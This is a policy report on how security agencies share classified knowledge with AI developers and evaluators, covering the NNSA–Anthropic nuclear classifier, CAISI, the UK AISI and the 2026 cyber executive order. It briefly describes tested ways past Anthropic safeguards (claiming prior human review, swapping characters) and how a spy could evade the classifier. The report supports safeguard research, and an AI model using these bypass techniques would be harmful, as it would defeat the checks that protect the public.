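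Another proposal, from a 2026 report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, is to make AI a critical infrastructure sector led by CISA, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The designation can bring companies free government services and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected agencies to fight over leading the sector and noted that the space industry had already sought a similar designation. A quicker alternative may be ANCHOR-CI, under which CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors.

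### When the federal money stops

An ISAC that relies on government funding can lose it. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, began receiving federal money in 2005 and used it to offer members free services, including a security operations centre. In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with MS-ISAC's parent body, the Center for Internet Security, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026). Inside Cybersecurity reported that cuts to the same funding closed the separate centre for election offices.

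The parent body briefly paid for MS-ISAC itself, then began charging for membership. Governments with annual operating budgets under $25 million can apply for a free first year. Even so, the centre has lost thousands of members, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to resume funding the centre.

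The large AI developers could easily pay for a centre themselves, so a cut in federal money would probably not close it. They would still depend on agencies for classified information. If a few rich members funded the centre, they could influence what it publishes or set fees that keep small developers out. Basing fees on revenue and giving civilian evaluators free membership would reduce both risks.

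### The example finding in an AI-ISAC

In the example finding, the state group and the model each take 4 days, which suggests that the model gives the group no uplift. This assumes the group would do no better with the model than the model does alone, and neither the agency nor the developer can check that by itself.

An AI-ISAC with cleared analysts could help identify users by comparing developers' records with classified information. For example, a developer might block an account for hacking and send the centre records showing that the user completed the same stage in 1 day with the model's help. The developer might not know who the user was, but an analyst could check the account's network addresses against classified information and find that they belong to the state group.

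| Evidence used | Days without AI | Days with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimate and laboratory test | 20 | 4 | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |
| Classified report and laboratory test | 4 | 4 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Classified report and developer's records | 4 | 1 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |

The last result is above the developer's twofold threshold for extra safeguards. The classified report alone would have led the developer to leave them out, but the combined evidence shows they are needed.

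The analyst would have to check the result before relying on it. The records cover only the group's work through that account. If the group spent 2 more days on the stage elsewhere, the real time would be 3 days and the uplift 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, which is below the threshold. The target might also have been unusually easy, and one case is too few to establish how the group normally performs.

The agency would then decide what the centre could tell the developer. The statement "At least one state group gains more than twofold from this model" would settle whether the model met the threshold without naming the group or giving its unaided speed. The agency might still delay the warning, because it could prefer to watch the group's other accounts while the developer would want to block them. The centre's rules should therefore set a deadline for the agency's reply and require it to explain any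 refusal to someone outside the agency who has clearance.

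## How nuclear weapons knowledge was turned into a safeguard at Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has used secret knowledge about those weapons to help Anthropic build a safeguard. It tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting, then gave the company a list of warning signs that staff could use outside that setting. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, and set it to look for worrying nuclear conversations among Claude's ordinary users.

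### Testing in a top secret environment

The tests began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff red teamed the model, trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

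Someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works can ask a model the questions that matter and tell whether its answers are right, which a company's own testers cannot do reliably. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on the o1 model that it could not fully assess some steps in making a weapon because it had used no classified information or restricted data (the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets). It still judged that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

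President Biden's October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* told the Department of Energy to try to develop rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear risks within 120 days, working with the NSA and the civilian body that later became CAISI. Some of the tests were to be classified and use restricted data. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million NNSA project that started in December 2025, more than a year after the memorandum. It lists limited AI infrastructure as an obstacle to evaluating models quickly. The project's funding also has to cover wildfire monitoring and radiation software.

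### From secret knowledge to a classifier

After about a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard from what the testers had learned. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process, and the table lists its steps.

| Step | Who did it | What crossed between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Write a list of risk indicators | NNSA, drawing on its red teaming | The list, at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive |
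| Build the classifier | Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams | Nothing |
| Write test prompts | Anthropic | Example prompts from NNSA |
| Check the classifier's labels | NNSA | Prompts and labels one way, corrections the other |
| Refine the classifier and repeat the check | Both | Further rounds of the same |
| Run it on real conversations | Anthropic | No user data |

The indicators separate possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's announcement gives no examples, but an indicator might distinguish questions about the material a weapon needs from questions about the dose a hospital patient receives. Such a list can leave the secure room because it describes worrying questions and need not contain the answers. The questions alone could still give a weapons designer hints, which is presumably why NNSA chose the list's contents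 so carefully.

Anthropic explained how it made the prompts for testing the classifier, but not how it trained the classifier. It could not share its users' conversations with NNSA, and NNSA could not share its secrets, so Anthropic generated artificial conversations from NNSA's examples. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled each one correctly.

NNSA's list and corrections largely defined what counted as worrying, which gave it more influence than supplying facts would have. Anthropic still decided whether to use the classifier, how much of its traffic to run it on, and what to do about flagged conversations.

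### The published results

In the test with artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but the percentages allow an estimate. Since every error was a missed query, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must equal 5.2% of the worrying prompts. Worrying prompts therefore made up about 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or 73%, of the set. A set of 316 prompts would fit all the figures:

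| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The test used only about 85 harmless prompts, so zero false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 43% chance of flagging none of the 85, and the test cannot confidently rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.5%.

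Real misuse is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. If Claude's users held 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 worrying ones, the classifier, at a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag 1,000 of the harmless conversations and about 95 of the worrying ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The test may also have overstated the classifier's accuracy, since Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples and refined the classifier on NNSA's feedback.

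### What happened in deployment

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. By then the classifier was already monitoring some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to identify these conversations as harmless.

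The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That shows it worked on live traffic, but the testers deliberately used worrying prompts. A spy would probably disguise the purpose of a question or spread it over several accounts.

Anthropic says the classifier performed well with real users but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for them. It also does not say what share of traffic it monitored, or whether the system caught anyone outside the company with bad intentions. Outsiders can follow the method and check the arithmetic, but cannot rerun the test without the prompts or judge the indicators without seeing them.

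Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a more basic objection. Khlaaf, who has worked in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier protects nothing. This is persuasive if the danger is that Claude will repeat a secret, but less so if Claude could work out something dangerous by combining public facts. NNSA's red teaming should have shown which is the case, but its findings are not public.

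Civilian testers could check the nuclear classifier more fully without the list becoming public. In tests of other safeguards, Anthropic gave US and British government red teamers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Giving civilian testers the same access to the nuclear classifier would show how easily a determined user could get past it.

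### Other developers and the 2026 dispute

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum now has a nuclear group, but it releases material only after expert review because publications could help attackers (Frontier Model Forum, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*). The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but does not report that any other developer has adopted Anthropic's.

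The partnership also proved politically fragile. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. NNSA said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear how this affected the nuclear work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, also published in February, has a short section on radiological and nuclear risks. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings for chemical and biological tests but none for nuclear ones. Anthropic might still be testing for nuclear risks and reporting the results elsewhere.

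The classifier didn't depend on the contracts, because it runs on Anthropic's own systems. Without the contracts, the company would lose NNSA's corrections and any new indicators, but the effect would be gradual because the physics of nuclear weapons does not change.

### Why hacking is harder

Knowledge of hacking differs from knowledge of nuclear weapons in ways that affect almost every step of the method.

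| | Nuclear weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge | Mainly a few governments | Companies, researchers, criminals and governments |
| How fast it ages | Slowly | Within months, as software and methods change |
| What else an attacker needs | Nuclear material, which is scarce and guarded | Often only a computer and a target |
| Who has good reason to ask | Few people need weapons details | Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers |

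The last row is the biggest problem for a classifier. A request to write code that exploits a flaw could come from a thief or a company checking how urgently it needs to fix the flaw, and the wording may be identical. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders asked the US government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and warned against taking strong tools away from defenders. A blocked defender or attacker may switch to another model.

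In the nuclear case, the question was usually enough to separate worrying users from harmless ones, but in hacking Anthropic also has to consider who is asking. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1, the version for general use, will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests out of caution. The company allows everyone to look for flaws in source code, and it offers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations.

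Missed cases are also more serious for hacking than for nuclear weapons, because an AI model can carry out much of a hacking attack itself. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a nuclear attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, so a few missed questions are unlikely to result in a bomb. The Forum's experts also found that many risks to nuclear facilities resemble risks to other infrastructure, so someone using Claude to break into a power station's computers might never ask about weapons.

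### Which steps carry over

Testing in a secure setting works at least as well for hacking, because agencies can test a model on real systems. A US official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding the flaws did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. Evaluators would draw different conclusions from the two accounts, and nobody without access to the tests can tell which is right.

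A list of indicators is still useful, but it would need an expiry date. NNSA and Anthropic took about 16 months from the first tests to the announcement, roughly four of them after the year of red teaming. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow about tenfold in 16 months and nearly double in four. Agencies would also have to describe behaviour over a whole session, such as trying stolen passwords on one machine after another, because single questions reveal little. The company would hold this list itself, unlike the classified signatures that internet providers used in 2011.

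Checking the safeguard on artificial cases is the step that carries over best to hacking, because these cases protect users' privacy and the agency's secrets as well as they did in nuclear work. But security agencies are poor judges of false alarms, since they don't know everything that defenders ask AI models to do. People who defend ordinary companies would need to label the harmless cases.

### The example finding in the checking step

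A list of warning signs, like a signature, could not convey the state group's speed, but the checking step could. Suppose the company makes up four hypothetical models that complete the stage in 1, 3, 5 and 12 days. It labels each one by its twofold rule, using the public baseline of 20 days. An analyst who has read the classified report labels them by the same rule, using the group's 4 days as the baseline.

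| Invented model's time | Company's label | Analyst's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 ÷ 1 = 20, safeguards | 4 ÷ 1 = 4, safeguards |
| 3 days | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7, safeguards | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.3, none |
| 5 days | 20 ÷ 5 = 4, safeguards | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, none |
| 12 days | 20 ÷ 12 = 1.7, none | 4 ÷ 12 = 0.3, none |

The agency sends back only "safeguards" or "none". From the first two rows, the company can infer that the group's baseline is more than 2 days and no more than 6. Its real model takes 4 days, so the uplift is at most 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which is below the threshold. As before, this assumes that the group would do no better with the model than the model does alone.

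With a tearline, the company has to know which fact to ask about. With this method, it could submit invented results for every stage of an intrusion and learn from the analyst's corrections where its public baselines were badly wrong. The company also keeps control of the twofold rule, whereas NNSA helped define what counted as worrying.

The labels can still reveal the secret baseline. Two more invented models, at 1.9 and 2 days, would place it between 3.8 and 4 days. The agency would therefore have to review each batch of labels as a single release and limit how many cases the company may submit.

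## Civilian evaluators beside security agencies: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

NNSA shared its nuclear knowledge with a single company. A security agency can instead help a civilian evaluator, which tests models from several companies and can publish what it finds. The United States has CAISI and Britain has the AI Security Institute, both inside civilian government departments. Neither can stop a company from releasing a model. They differ in how they work with the intelligence agencies and how much they tell the public.

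### CAISI's agreements and staff

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, adding an S for "Super Intelligence." NIST describes it on its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as industry's main contact in government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods.

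CAISI depends on developers' consent to test their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes give it a version of a model with weaker safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses.

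The total of 40 measures how much testing CAISI does, not whether the tests change anything. Some evidence suggests they do. In earlier work on Anthropic's safeguards, the testers found that a user could get past them by claiming a person had already reviewed the request, or by swapping some characters for others. Anthropic fixed both problems. However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer flaws or reported its findings privately.

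CAISI has no power over model releases. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that officials were not blocking releases when CAISI announced the May agreements, though early reviews could affect when and how a model came out. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls took them offline, but that it was only peripherally involved in the decision. An agency that shared a secret with CAISI would therefore be informing an adviser with fairly little influence.

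CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The White House removed one CAISI director in April, four days into the job, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

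CAISI's staff are federal employees, so their department can put them forward for security clearances without the sponsor and facility clearance that a company needs. Their investigations still take as long as anyone else's. A small team also suffers more when a cleared member leaves, because only a few people can both read an agency's report and know which test it affects.

CAISI's predecessor set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024 to gain knowledge it lacked. The Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments joined, bringing in the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. In such a group, an NSA analyst can hear which baseline the testers are using and notice if it is wrong, whereas an analyst writing a tearline has to guess what the reader needs. The NSA's AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations,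 according to reports cited in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued in October, gave civilian and security agencies separate roles in testing AI models. The Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's predecessor, was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, including tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid, systematic classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

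President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The table compares the two arrangements for cyber testing.

| Task | October 2024 memorandum | After June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests | CAISI leads | CAISI still leads, according to NIST |
| Classified tests | The NSA, in coordination with CAISI | The NSA, Treasury and CISA develop the classified benchmark, and NIST is only consulted |
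| Sharing results | Every agency that tests models sends CAISI its results within 30 days | No such duty in the published memorandum |
| Warning a developer about a dangerous model | CAISI is the main contact | CAISI keeps its agreements, and the NSA builds its own partnerships |
| Reporting to the President | CAISI reports on its tests at least once a year | No such duty in the published memorandum |

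The 30-day rule was the most useful part of the old arrangement for an AI cyber assessment because a civilian evaluator didn't have to know that a classified result existed before asking for it. The rule had a large exception, because agencies had to share results only as far as the protection of classified information allowed. An NSA official could have complied by sending a single line without the evidence, but CAISI would at least have known that its own result and the NSA's disagreed.

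The old memorandum also made one civilian body responsible for telling developers about serious risks. A company that received a warning could ask CAISI about it, and CAISI could ask the agency that ran the test. Without these rules, agencies can still advise one another, and CAISI has continued to coordinate with the intelligence agencies, but that coordination now depends more on goodwill.

The 2026 memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. It does not mention Commerce. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and joint red-teaming exercises. Their stated aim is to help secure American AI technology, including against distillation, so a company might learn a lot about who wants to steal its model without learning how fast a hacking group works.

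The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must also write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. White House officials review them before publication, "where appropriate". If the methods were published, CAISI could use them to check its own tests. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could contain rules on sharing results that outsiders cannot see.

### The order to stop publishing

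A week after CAISI announced the May agreements, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. The department and the White House did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said White House officials had ordered the May announcement removed. CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies internally.

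White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, that the whole administration was working closely together, and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and called its cybersecurity expertise world-class. He argued that published tests help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses away from insecure models through its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

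The halt was not total. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released its results on 17 July, more than a month after the Journal's report. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. This result is useful for estimating uplift, because withholding an American model protects the public for only about four months if anyone can then download one that hacks as well.

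CAISI and its partners have also continued to publish methods. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark made through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, NIST listed a CAISI guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. CAISI appears to be allowed to publish work on Chinese models and on methods, but not its findings about leading American models. This is an inference from a handful of documents, and it fits the Journal's account of a halt to model assessments.

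By late 2026 CAISI was also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about CAISI.

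Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress CAISI's findings. Supporters reply that a centre near the President might get more attention and money. Both could be right, but neither outcome would make it easier for outsiders to check the findings. The testing rules are also hard to check. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to hand over key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

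Publishing evaluation results lets people without clearances find mistakes in how agency knowledge was used. If CAISI publishes a model's score, the human baseline and the uplift, a security firm that has investigated similar intrusions can object that the baseline is too slow. If CAISI can tell only the developer and the White House, a wrong baseline is more likely to go uncorrected. The NSA could correct it, but then only the NSA would be checking its own evidence.

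### Britain's institute and its ties to GCHQ

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian department. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that is Britain's closest equivalent to the NSA. The NCSC was set up to deal with the public and companies, so it already had staff whose job was to turn secret knowledge into advice an ordinary business could use. AISI can therefore get help from an intelligence agency through a body used to speaking in public.

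Transformer reports that AISI works with the NCSC and other agencies, contributes to regulation, and seems to have more influence across government than CAISI, although it has no regulatory powers. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director.

A director who has worked at GCHQ knows which team there might hold a useful finding and how to ask for it. But he may also bring the agency's habits, including its caution about publishing. The institute's publications show little sign of this so far. When it published the Zero Energy result in December 2026, it disclosed its own failed prediction and configuration error.

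In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Claude Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios. Because the intelligence side relied on the civilian side for this access, each has a reason to keep the other informed, which strengthens AISI's position when it asks for help. The arrangement also makes it more likely that both look at the same model. In the US, Anthropic dealt separately with the NSA and CAISI, and CISA had no access at that point.

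The public material doesn't show what the British agencies did with Mythos Preview or what they told AISI afterwards. If they tested it against methods they knew from intelligence, AISI would benefit from a list of the stages at which the model did better or worse than real attackers. AISI could then test those stages itself and publish its own scores.

Staff can also carry knowledge between the two bodies. British officials often spend a year or two on secondment to another part of government and then return. An NCSC analyst seconded to AISI would keep her clearance and see the tests every day, so she could spot a mistaken assumption that nobody had thought to ask about. Like the cleared test lead at an AI company, she still couldn't tell uncleared colleagues why the assumption was wrong if the reason was secret. But AISI is part of the government, so her clearance would not depend on a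 contract that an agency could cancel.

British vetting also excludes fewer foreign researchers than American vetting does. It does not always require citizenship, but it depends heavily on how long someone has lived in the country, typically about five years for regular access to secret material. Top-level clearance, which is required for much signals intelligence, is harder for a foreigner to get.

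The NCSC's Industry 100 scheme moves people in the other direction, with companies lending the centre staff, usually part-time, while continuing to pay them. The secondees must pass security vetting. The centre gains technical knowledge it lacks, and the secondees learn how its staff think about threats. If a tester from an AI developer joined for a day a week, she could tell NCSC analysts which facts about attackers would change a company's tests, and the analysts could then look for findings they could release.

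Secondment favours large developers, because a company must spare a skilled person and pay for work it does not control. The secondee might also see information about a competitor's model or security. The centre could limit her to work on attackers and keep her away from anything about particular developers, which it would have to do anyway for developers to keep sending it candid reports.

AISI and the NCSC also publish together. Their joint article of September 2025 asked whether the methods companies use to handle reports of software flaws could work for flaws in AI safeguards. For Zero Energy, AISI reported what the models did, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC gave his view of how the network compared with real British ones. Readers could therefore accept the measured score while doubting Haigh's judgement, which drew on the NCSC's experience.

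### What the 32-step test measures

AISI's best-known cyber test, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, shows how much a civilian evaluator can do with little apparent help from a security agency. An Anthropic model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model that finished 6 times in 10 would have to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time (0.984^32 ≈ 0.6). In practice some steps are much harder than others, so a model probably gets through most of them easily and fails at a few. An evaluator learns more by recording the furthest step reached in each attempt than by recording only whether the model finished, because the furthest step shows where a model gets stuck and whether its successor gets past that point.

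With 6 successes in 10 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A second model that finished 9 of 10 would not necessarily be better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance between a fifth and a quarter of the time. AISI can therefore be confident that a model can complete the attack, but not about how often it would do so. Each run of a long test uses a lot of computing, which may limit how many attempts an evaluator can make.

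The comparison with human experts is weaker than the score because AISI only estimated that experts would need 20 hours. If they really need 10, any speedup AISI calculates from the estimate is twice as large as it should be. AISI could improve the estimate without classified information by paying several teams of professional testers to attack the same network and timing them.

Agency knowledge seems to have played little part in the test. Companies hire SpecterOps, the private firm that AISI thanked for building its ranges, to break into their networks, and the methods for doing so are mostly well documented. The NCSC's only publicly described contribution to a range was its review of Zero Energy's security design. AISI could publish the 32-step results without asking an intelligence agency to declassify anything, which helps explain why they reached the public so readily.

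An agency could still say whether the test's 32 steps resemble an intrusion by a state group. If such groups usually skip a third of the steps because they buy stolen passwords, the test overstates how much a model would help them. AISI can publish the scores with its own caveats and add the agency's view later, so slow declassification would not delay them.

### The example finding at both bodies

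Suppose that in the US, CAISI tests the developer's model and reports a fivefold uplift over the public baseline. The NSA has the classified report, which implies that the state group would gain nothing from the model.

Under the 2024 rules, the NSA would have had to send CAISI its classified evaluation of the same model within 30 days, at least in summary. A cleared CAISI official would have seen that the two results differed, asked why, and worked with the NSA on wording for the developer. Under the 2026 arrangements, the NSA can tell the developer directly, use the figure only in its own benchmark, or keep it to itself. CAISI might go on reporting a fivefold uplift for every attacker. If a company heard "fivefold" from one agency and "no concern" from another, no one would be obliged to reconcile the two findings.

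In Britain, AISI and the NCSC could also adjust the comparison for the difference between real and simulated networks. The state group took 4 days on real victims' networks, while the model took 4 days in a simulation, where a stage may be easier or harder. If AISI paid a skilled team to attempt the stage on the same simulated network, the team might need 10 days. The public estimate for such a team on real networks is 20 days, so the stage would take about half as long in the simulation, and the state group's 4 days would correspond to about 2 days there.

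| Comparison | Days without AI | Days with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled team, real network against simulation | 20 | 4 | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |
| Skilled team, both in the simulation | 10 | 4 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |
| State group, real network against simulation | 4 | 4 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| State group, both in the simulation | 2 | 4 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |

Only the last two rows use the secret. AISI could publish the other two and tell the developer that the uplift for an ordinary skilled team is 2.5, not 5. An NCSC analyst could calculate the last row in a secure room and tell AISI only that the uplift for at least one state group is below the developer's twofold threshold.

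The conversion also helps protect the secret. A reader who knows the model's 4 days and the twofold threshold can work out that the group would need less than 8 days in the simulation, and so less than 16 on a real network. This upper bound reveals much less than the group's true figure of 4 days.

One team's time is weak evidence for the conversion. The state group might also be fast on real networks because it prepares for months, which would not help it in an unfamiliar simulation. But the uplift would pass the threshold only if the group took more than 8 days in the simulation, over twice its time on real networks. The answer would therefore probably hold even if the conversion were fairly inaccurate, provided that the group would do no better with the model than the model does alone. AISI would give the developer that answer as advice, and the developer would decide whether to add the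 safeguards.

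## The 2026 US order that classified the cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the NSA use its knowledge of hacking to assess AI models without releasing any of it. The NSA and other agencies run a classified test of the models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director, whose agency holds the secret evidence, decides which models reach the threshold. This avoids the slow work of declassifying findings for a civilian evaluator such as CAISI, whose parent body is only consulted.

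### The terms of section 3

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. The table summarises the clauses from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
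|---|---|---|
| 3(a), benchmark | A classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and the human baselines |
| 3(a), threshold | A level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | Any public definition |
| 3(a), sharing | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Whether a developer always sees its own result |
| 3(a), designation | The NSA's director decides, after consulting White House officials, CISA's director and the Pentagon | Any appeal |
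| 3(b), early access | Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it | How an organisation becomes a trusted partner |
| 3(c), no licensing | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Whether officials could use other laws to the same effect |

The wording on designation is ambiguous. The order requires the agencies to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean that the director alone sets the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reads this as the agencies setting the threshold together and the director judging each model. The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) also says that the NSA makes the final decision on which models qualify. On either reading, the other officials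 can advise the director but cannot outvote the director.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, even if the public gets it later. The developer and the government choose these organisations for early access, partly to strengthen infrastructure. If a developer gave its partners a model 30 days before launch, the government could have it 60 days before the public.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, because he did not want to endanger America's lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His AI adviser, David Sacks, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" that would let laboratories comply without delaying releases. A developer can avoid delay only if it can spend those 30 days on checks it would have done anyway.

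The order's bar on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, though Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) treats it as evidence of a voluntary approach. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the benchmark and still lose its market under a different law.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argued that developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA could buy access to a released model and test it without the developer's help.

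The order attaches no direct duty to the label. But it directs CISA to help hospitals, community banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so the label could bring a developer customers. The label could also expose a developer to government pressure. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the government can influence developers through procurement, research funding and export controls. Leading companies might have little choice but to participate if officials came to expect it of anyone seeking a federal contract.

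### What a developer learns from a hidden test

The answers to a published test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. Classifying the test avoids this. Civilian evaluators can also avoid it by keeping their tasks private, but they cannot base those tasks on classified tradecraft unless their staff have clearances.

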